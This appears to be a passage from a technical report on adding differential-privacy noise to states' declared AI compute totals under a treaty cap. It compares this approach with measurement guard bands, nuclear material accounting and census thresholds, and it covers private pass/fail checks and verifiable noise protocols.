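Noise of scale 90 protects A for only one round. Protecting A for eight rounds takes more noise, and the distance between the cap and the alarm line grows in proportion to the noise. For Gaussian noise, that distance is 2.33 standard deviations at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Noise | Standard deviation | Distance for 1% false alarms | Highest safe total under a cap of 1,500 |
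| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace, one round, ε = 1 | 127 | 352 | 1,148 |
| Laplace, eight rounds, total ε = 1 | 1,018 | 2,817 | None |
| Fresh Gaussian, eight rounds, total μ = 1 | 255 | 592 | 908 |
| Weighted draws, eight rounds, hiding one change of 90 at μ = 1 | Up to 155 | 360 | 1,140 |

With the eight-round Laplace noise, even a state with no chips would appear to exceed the cap 6% of the time. The weighted draws need about the same distance from the cap as one round of Laplace noise, but they give a weaker guarantee, which covers only one change at a time.

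Inspectors could average several rounds, just as a rival can. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires some civil plants to do something similar for weapons-usable material. They must analyse sequences of test results for patterns of loss, as well as investigate single large discrepancies.

With fresh Laplace noise of scale 90, averaging eight rounds would reduce the distance above the cap needed for a 1% false-alarm rate from 352 to roughly 105. But A's protection would weaken at the same rate, because the rival can average the same eight figures. With the Gaussian noise of standard deviation 255, the distance after eight rounds would still be 209, and it would apply only to an overrun that had lasted all eight rounds.

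### Guard bands in measurement

Every laboratory that checks a product against a limit has to decide what to do when the result is close to that limit. The standard guidance is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement organisations and reissued by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

The guide's simplest rule, called simple acceptance or shared risk, accepts any item whose measured value is within the limit. Treating a noisy 1,500 as the dividing line applies this rule. According to the guide, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% when the measured value is very close to the limit.

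A laboratory can make one kind of error rarer, and the other more common, by putting a guard band between the legal limit and the line it uses for decisions. If the line is inside the limit, the rule is called guarded acceptance. A common choice is a band of two standard uncertainties, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad item to at most 2.3% when errors follow a bell curve. With Laplace noise of scale 90, two standard deviations are 255, so the line would be at 1,245. A state exactly at the cap would pass about 3% of the time, because large errors are more common than under a bell curve. Passing would then be good evidence of compliance, but the example state would fail 91% of the time even in round 1.

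Guarded rejection sets the threshold for action beyond the limit, as the parties do when they raise the alarm threshold above the cap. In OIML's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% to enforce a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should act only on readings of 107 km/h or more. To be equally sure that a compute total exceeded the cap, the parties would need to set the alarm threshold at about 2,059.

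The noisy total needs a band of 37%, compared with 7% for the speed gun. A driver can also slow down by 7 km/h much more easily than a state can do without a third of its chips.

The guide also describes limits on how uncertain a measurement may be. In one legal example, the range of permitted values has to be at least 12 standard uncertainties wide. If the permitted range is 0 to 1,500 and the noise has a standard deviation of 127, the range is 11.8 standard uncertainties wide and narrowly fails. This ratio is a poor guide for a tight cap, though. OIML notes that wrong decisions are rare if few items are near the limit and common if many are, and a state that wants as much compute as it can legally have will be near the limit in every round.

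### Nuclear material that doesn't add up

International nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check whether a state has diverted material from a plant. According to the IAEA, they take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the measured stock at the end. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

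MUF is seldom exactly zero in plants that process powder or liquid, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error to judge whether measurement error alone could explain the discrepancy. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants and 1% at plants that reprocess plutonium. By comparison, the noise on the example state's round 1 total is 9%.

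Even a 1% error in measuring 800 kg of plutonium is 8 kg, which the IAEA says could be enough for a bomb. A state could try to hide a theft inside the expected error. Inspectors call this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for).

In the United States, *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1985) limits the error itself. Plants with moderately sensitive material must investigate and report a standard error above 0.125% of the active inventory, which is roughly everything that was in the plant or passed through it. They must also report any discrepancy larger than both three standard errors and a fixed quantity, such as 200 grams of plutonium, and give its probable cause.

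If the parties to a compute cap of 1,500 held the standard error to 0.125% of the cap, it would be about 2. An alarm set three standard errors above the cap, at about 1,506, would almost never go off by mistake and would catch practically every overrun of 60. With the Laplace noise, an alarm set three standard deviations above the cap would be at 1,882.

For less sensitive material, regulators set a quantity for each site, and the test must have a 90% chance of detecting a loss of that size. If the parties wanted the same chance of detecting an overrun of 60, the alarm would have to go off at 1,415, which is below the cap. The example state would then have a false alarm 42% of the time in round 1 and 76% of the time from round 3 on. Nuclear regulators can choose the detection rate and still have few false alarms because they keep the error small.

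Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in solution. At facilities where all the material is in separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero and treats any other value as a sign of a problem. A data centre also holds identifiable items, so adding deliberate noise to its compute declaration loses the accuracy that makes such facilities easy to check.

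### Does it matter that the error is deliberate?

The calculation for a single alarm is the same whether the error comes from deliberate noise or from measurement. Deliberate noise has an advantage, because the parties know its distribution and it is unbiased, whereas plant operators have to estimate the bias in their measurements and correct for it.

The source of the error matters after an alarm. A plant operator can measure the material again, clean out the pipes or look for mistakes in the records. The example state has nothing to investigate, since the cause is a random draw. A second draw would use more of the privacy budget, and revealing the true total would end the protection altogether.

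Unlike a plant operator, the state also knows its own error. An innocent state could clear itself by revealing the error, but anyone could then subtract it from the published figure to get the exact total. If some states clear themselves this way, those that refuse will look guilty. At 1,480, the state would face this choice in two rounds out of five.

A cheating state benefits most from knowing its error when it reuses the same error every round. With a permanent error of −37, it could hold up to 1,537 indefinitely without setting off an alarm at 1,500. A permanent error above 20, which has a 40% chance at scale 90, would make a state with 1,480 appear to violate the cap in every round.

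Nuclear accounting supports using alarm thresholds where some error is unavoidable, but not adding noise deliberately. Nuclear regulators treat error as a weakness that someone could exploit, and they require plants to reduce it. A privacy designer can't reduce the added noise without giving up protection.

### Does a tight cap already reveal the total?

Noise may not even achieve its purpose under a tight cap, because a rival might work out the total from the cap itself. The argument has three premises:

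1. The state builds up to its cap.
2. The rival knows this.
3. The state complies.

If all three are true, the total is just below the cap, and the rival knows it to within the headroom before the state publishes anything. Suppose the rival is sure that the headroom is between 0 and 100, and considers every value in that range equally likely. It then already knows as much as it would learn from a published band 100 wide, with an error of 29 on the total. The noisy figure would lower that error only to 28. This is consistent with differential privacy, which limits only what the published figure adds to a rival's knowledge.

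No such cap on compute has existed, so there is no evidence on the first premise for compute. The nearest comparison is New START. Russia had 1,447 deployed warheads in September 2020, 7% below its limit of 1,550. A rival that assumed Russia was at the limit would have overestimated by 103 warheads, though it would have been right to assume Russia was within 10% of it. This is one figure from one treaty, and deployed counts also vary with maintenance.

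Chips earn money, so a state with enough chips and electricity would probably use most of its allowance. A state short of either might stay far below the cap. Whether a state's total is near the cap also depends on where the parties set it. An observer could infer very little about a state with 1,480 from a cap of 3,000.

The noisy test makes the first premise less likely, because it gives the state a reason to stay well below the cap. A state that accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm would stop at 1,148, while one that accepts 10% would stop at 1,355. A rival that doesn't know how much risk the state accepts can only place the total between those two figures. This range of 207 protects the state more than a range of 100 would, but it requires the state to leave at least 145 unused.

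The second premise would be hard to establish from outside. The rival's own estimate of the total has an error of about 246, so the rival can't reliably tell a state with 1,480 from one with 1,250. It would have to judge the state's motives, or wait for behaviour that only makes sense near the cap. For example, a state with 1,480 that opens a new hall of 60 has to remove at least 40 elsewhere, so a rival might notice old halls closing whenever new ones open.

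The third premise assumes compliance with the cap, which is what the declaration is supposed to show. A rival can treat the cap as an upper limit on the total only if it is already certain of compliance, and in that case it doesn't need the declaration.

Even if all three premises hold, the argument applies only to the level of the total, not to changes in it. D's 60 in round 2 fits within the headroom of 100, so the cap wouldn't have revealed it, and noise can still hide an expansion like this. Under a tight cap, though, adding noise to the level makes compliance harder to judge, and a well-informed rival may already know what the noise hides.

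### Legal thresholds and census counts

Public bodies have had to decide whether to apply exact legal thresholds to noisy figures. In the United States, a county or other voting district must provide election materials in a minority language if the number of speakers meets certain conditions. One is that more than 10,000 voting-age citizens, or more than 5% of those who speak the language, have limited English. The Census Bureau uses published counts to decide which districts must provide the materials.

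Pujol and colleagues simulated the decisions for Spanish speakers with Laplace noise on the counts, running each setting 1,000 times. They treated the published 2016 data as the truth, under which 175 of 5,180 districts qualified. At ε = 1, 92% of the qualifying districts kept their status in more than 95% of the runs, but the lowest rate for any of them was about 55%. At ε = 0.1, Maricopa County in Arizona qualified in every run, while Knox County in Texas qualified in only 63%. Both counties had the same amount of noise, and the difference came entirely from their distances from the thresholds. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) also found that errors in these decisions depend strongly on the distance to the threshold.

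A treaty would have the same problem with states of different sizes. If every state used noise of scale 90, a state with a cap of 300 couldn't get its false alarm rate down to 1% even by switching off every chip. The parties could let that state use less noise, but this would protect a smaller range around each of its facilities.

Pujol and colleagues also tried a remedy much like a guard band. They gave a district language materials whenever the probability that it qualified was above a chosen level, which could be low. At ε = 1, this could raise the worst-placed district's chance of getting the materials it qualified for from 54% to 80%, but the number of districts that got materials without qualifying rose from 334 to 870. Providing some unnecessary ballots is acceptable to protect voters, but allowing more overruns to protect compliant states is harder to justify, because the cap exists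 to prevent overruns.

They also found that noise with smaller average errors can produce worse decisions. A more elaborate method had 30% less error than Laplace noise at ε = 0.01, yet some qualifying districts lost their status in every run. This happened because the method sometimes blended their counts with those of districts that didn't qualify. A designer should therefore compare noise schemes by their false alarms and missed violations as well as their standard deviations.

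The Census Bureau avoids noise in the most consequential threshold decision, which is how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives based on its population. Pujol and colleagues report that the Bureau gives up privacy protection here for the sake of accuracy, which the law supports. In the 2020 census, the Bureau added noise to many other counts but left the state populations exact.

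The Census Bureau's exact state population counts are a good precedent for judging a cap by the exact total, but a weaker one for publishing that total. One resident is such a small part of a state's population that the exact count reveals almost nothing about any individual, but Facility A has 64% of the example state's compute in round 1. The parties to a cap would also need an exact figure for their decision, but they would need a way to check it without making it public.

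## Checking the exact total in private and publishing only pass or fail

Noise conflicts with a tight cap because inspectors and the public use the same published figure. A state could instead prove its exact total to someone who keeps it secret, and publish only whether the total is within the cap. In round 3, the exact total of 1,480 thousand H100e is below the cap of 1,500 thousand, so the published result would be a pass. Noise could no longer cause a false alarm, and a declared total even 1 thousand over the cap would fail. The state could still publish a noisy figure alongside the result to show readers roughly how much compute it has.

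There are three main ways to run such a check. A trusted secretariat could hold the register, inspect the sites and announce the result, as long as it kept the register from the other parties. Alternatively, the state could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince other governments that its total is within the cap without revealing anything else. It would first publish a commitment to each facility's capacity, a coded number that fixes the capacity without revealing it. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) uses commitments that anyone can combine, so combining the five facilities' commitments would give a commitment to the total. The state would then commit to the binary digits of the headroom, the cap minus the total, and prove that each is 0 or 1, which is possible only if the headroom isn't negative. In the third method, a joint encrypted computation, each operator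 would split its capacity into random-looking shares and give one to each of several parties, who could compute the result together without seeing any operator's capacity.

Some proposals for checking how states use their chips already allow a test to run on data that the other side doesn't see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on data they keep from one another. He doubts that current hardware for such private computation could withstand attacks by the United States or China, so he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes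 a design in which the verifier gets only commitments to the evidence and a disclosure in a format that both sides agreed beforehand. Checking a total is much easier than checking a workload, since it takes one addition and one comparison.

All of these methods test the register that the state provides, so inspectors still have to count chips. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. The methods also hide only the inputs, so once the state announces a pass, anyone can draw conclusions from it, however good the cryptography is.

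### What a pass reveals

A pass shows that the total is between 0 and 1,500. A rival that already assumed compliance learns nothing from this. But suppose a rival's outside estimates add up to 1,400, with a standard error of 246. Those estimates leave a 34% chance that the state is over the cap, which the pass rules out. The rival's error on A then drops from 234 to about 168. Publishing the total with noise of scale 90 would have reduced the error to about 125, and publishing the exact total would have reduced it to 72.

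A pass also gives a rival an upper limit on A, which is the cap minus the capacities the rival knows. This limit is exactly the headroom higher than the one the rival would get by subtracting from a published total.

| Capacities the rival knows | Round 1, exact total | Round 1, pass | Round 3, exact total | Round 3, pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,480 | 1,500 |
| B | 1,150 | 1,250 | 1,230 | 1,250 |
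| B, C, D and E | 900 | 1,000 | 930 | 950 |
| **True capacity of A** | **900** | **900** | **930** | **930** |

Under a tight cap, a pass therefore gives upper limits almost as close as those from the exact total. In round 3, a rival who knows the other four capacities can conclude that A has at most 950, which is 2% above its actual 930. The exact total would have revealed the 930. But a pass gives no lower limit, so the rival can't rule out that A has only 500.

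Publishing only pass or fail protects against differencing much better than publishing totals. The example state passes in all eight rounds, so a rival can't calculate D's 60 or A's 30 from the results. A rival can also average repeated noisy totals to get closer to the true figure, but repeated passes give it no new information if nothing has changed.

### A pass after a new hall opens

As with bands, passes reveal more to a rival who knows how much the state has built. If D opens a hall of 60 in round 2 and the state still passes, its round 1 total was at most 1,440. In general,

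round 1 total ≤ cap − largest net growth since round 1

By round 3 the net growth is 80, so the limit falls to 1,420, only 20 above the true 1,400. B's operator can then work out that A had at most 1,170 in round 1, compared with 1,150 from the exact total.

A rival with just satellite images of D's hall could be fairly sure only that the round 1 total was below about 1,471. That limit would be wrong if the new hall was still half empty or the state had quietly retired old chips elsewhere.

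A failure supplies the missing lower limit. Suppose the state opened another hall of 60 in round 9 and then failed the check. A rival that knew about the hall could place the round 8 total between 1,440 and 1,500.

### Several caps, or a cap that moves

Answers against different thresholds narrow the range from both sides, because each pass can lower the upper limit and each failure can raise the lower one. A rival that could choose the thresholds would always ask about the middle of the remaining range. For the round 1 total of 1,400, after the pass at 1,500, this would go as follows:

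| Threshold | Answer | Remaining range | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 750 | Fail | 750 to 1,500 | 750 |
| 1,125 | Fail | 1,125 to 1,500 | 375 |
| 1,312.5 | Fail | 1,312.5 to 1,500 | 187.5 |
| 1,406.25 | Pass | 1,312.5 to 1,406.25 | 93.75 |

This is a binary search. Each answer halves the range, so narrowing it to a width w takes

log₂(1,500/w) answers, rounded up

For a band of 100 that is four answers, and eleven would find the total to within 1 thousand H100e.

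No state would agree to answer questions like these, but a treaty's own rules could have a similar effect. If the parties fixed all thresholds in advance, they would need 14 below the cap to guarantee placing any total within a band of 100, which amounts to publishing bands. But two thresholds can be enough if the total happens to fall between them. Suppose states above 1,400 have to accept extra inspections. From round 2 on, the example state would pass at 1,500 and fail at 1,400, so everyone would know its total to within 100. A limit on single facilities could expose A directly. If no facility may exceed 1,000, a pass in round 1 shows that A is at most 1,000, which is only 11% above its true size.

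A falling cap can also narrow down a state's total. If the parties lowered the cap from 1,600 by 50 per round while the state stayed at 1,480, the state would pass at 1,600, 1,550 and 1,500 and fail at 1,450. These results would place its total above 1,450 and no higher than 1,500. If the state instead reduced its total in time to pass every round, the results would reveal only upper limits.

The riskiest design is a cap tied to a rival's capacity. If the example state may have up to 1.5 times its rival's capacity, the rival changes the threshold whenever it builds or retires chips. A rival with a capacity of 1,000 learns whether the example state's total exceeds 1,500, and if it reduces its capacity to 960, it learns whether the total exceeds 1,440.

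### Random verdicts

An exact verdict doesn't satisfy differential privacy. For a state at exactly 1,500, a little more capacity turns a certain pass into a certain failure, and no value of ε allows that. The sparse vector technique solves this by making the answer random. In its textbook form, for a sensitivity Δ, it works like this:

1. Before the first round, the state adds Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε to the cap and keeps the result secret.
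2. In every round, it adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4Δ/ε to its total.
3. It announces a pass if the noisy total is below the noisy cap. At the first failure, it announces the failure and stops.

The whole series of results satisfies ε-differential privacy, however many passes it contains, because only a failure uses up the privacy budget. Noisy totals need more noise as the number of rounds grows, so publishing only pass or fail is an advantage for a state that expects to pass for decades.

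The verdicts are close to random, though. For a protected range of 90 and ε = 1, the two scales are 180 and 360. The example state would fail round 1 41% of the time and would pass all eight rounds about 5% of the time. A state with 1,560 would pass a single round 44% of the time.

States would rarely accept a random verdict in a treaty, since a failure could lead to sanctions or give other states a reason to withdraw. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and wants a procedure that traces each anomaly to error or malice. That procedure would not work for a random failure, which comes from neither. States also have little reason to accept a random verdict if they can check the exact total in private. Randomness is easier to defend in choosing which sites to inspect, because the inspection can still reach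 an exact finding.

### A noisy figure next to an exact pass

A noisy figure can appear to contradict the pass published beside it. With noise of scale 90, the figure exceeds the cap 40% of the time from round 3 on, so readers might see a pass next to 1,570. The state could avoid this by trimming, or publishing the cap of 1,500 whenever the noisy figure is higher. Once the pass is public, trimming reveals nothing more, because it uses only the noisy figure and the cap. Without a separate pass-or-fail result, trimming would be a serious mistake, because every violator would appear to comply.

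Trimming also biases the figure. It removes large positive errors and leaves the negative ones, so on average the published figure is too low by

(scale/2) × e^(−headroom/scale)

That is 15 in round 1, 29 in round 2 and 36 from round 3 on. Trimming the six figures from the earlier averaging example would lower their average from 1,444 to 1,418, further from the true 1,480. Trimming also makes growth look smaller, because the total rises by 80 between rounds 1 and 3 but the average trimmed figure rises by only 59.

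Redrawing the noise until the figure falls below the cap would be worse. The average error in round 3 would double to 73. The privacy loss could also rise from 1 to about 1.5, because the chance of a redraw depends on the true total. It would be simpler to publish the untrimmed figure with the scale of its noise and let readers trim it themselves.

The noise doesn't hide what a pass reveals. In round 3, the noise should make it hard to tell whether A has 930 or 1,020, but a rival who knows the other four capacities can already use the pass to rule out anything above 950.

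### Who draws the noise

A state that draws its own noise could draw ten times and publish the lowest result. With a noise scale of 90, the published figure would typically be about 181 too low, so a total of 1,480 would be published as about 1,300. Nobody could prove this from one figure, because an honest draw is that low about 7% of the time. The state couldn't use the low figure to hide a breach, because the pass or fail result depends on the exact total, but it would still mislead the public about the size of its total.

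Biswas and Cormode call the noise a "convenient smokescreen" for this kind of manipulation. Their protocol lets the state know the noise but not choose it:

1. The state picks a large number of private bits, publishes a commitment to each and proves that each is 0 or 1.
2. The state and a verifier toss a public coin for every bit. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals one, and the sum decides the toss, so the coin is fair if at least one side is honest.
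3. The state flips every private bit whose coin came up 1.
4. The state adds the number of ones to its total and publishes the sum. The verifier checks the arithmetic by combining the commitments.

The coins make the bits random even if the state picked them in bad faith. The verifier sees the coins but not the bits, so it doesn't learn the noise. On average, half the bits are ones, and readers can subtract that average from the published result. A state that dislikes the result could still quit before publishing it. The verifier would notice, but the treaty would have to count quitting as a failure to declare. Otherwise, the state could start again until it got a result it liked.

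In a test with a million records and ε around 1, the computation took about 19 seconds, not counting communication. Proving that the bits were valid took 6.6 seconds, checking the proofs took 6.7 and tossing the coins took 5.0. The computation time rises with the number of bits. For a standard deviation of 127 thousand H100e, the state would need about 65,000 bits if it counted in thousands of H100e, but 65 billion if it counted single H100e.

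Biswas and Cormode also prove that in any such protocol, either a declarer with unlimited computing power could cheat or a verifier with unlimited computing power could break the privacy guarantee. A state that wants its register to stay secret for decades would prefer a protocol that leaves the risk of cheating.

*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier way to generate noise jointly. A group of data holders contribute random bits as secret shares, randomise them with public coins and reveal only the final noisy sum. No participant knows the noise in advance. The method works if fewer than a third of the participants misbehave, so tolerating one cheat takes at least four participants, and two rival states couldn't use it on their own. It makes little sense to hide the noise in one state's total from that state, which can work out the noise by subtracting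 its true total from the published figure. The method is better suited to a joint total, where no member knows the others' capacities.

Recent work makes verifiable noise more efficient and covers more ways of cheating. In *VDDP*, Sun and He (2025) consider several servers that each add noise. The servers could secretly coordinate their errors to push the sum in one direction, even if each server's noise looks correct by itself. Random input from the verifier prevents this, but only if the verifier follows the protocol, which rival states might not take for granted.

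Sun and He report that the older method of counting random bits takes more than 30 minutes at ε = 0.001. Their own method produces its proofs between 50 and about 4 million times faster, although some of the older method's longest times are estimates. It builds the noise one binary digit at a time, so the computation needed grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the noise scale. It could therefore be practical for a state to count single H100e.

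Protection against collusion makes the total less accurate. Some servers might leave out their noise or reveal it to a rival, so each server has to add enough noise to protect the data on its own. If four servers each add noise with a standard deviation of 127, the noise in the published total has a standard deviation of 254.

In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), the data holder and a server each supply part of the randomness, and the holder must prove that it knows its committed value before it receives the server's part. Without this order, a state could adjust its own part to get the sum it wanted. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) also has the prover and verifier generate committed noise together.

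*PAC to the Future* (2026) uses a different definition of privacy. It derives the noise from a seed (a starting number) and proves that the calculation used the committed settings, without revealing them. For a compute declaration, the seed would have to come from a source the state can't control. Otherwise, the state could try different seeds until one gave a convenient figure.

Noise software can also put the state that uses it at risk. Sun and He (2025) show in *GPM* that a supplier can build in a weakness that tests of the output don't detect, and they recommend open-source software for this reason.
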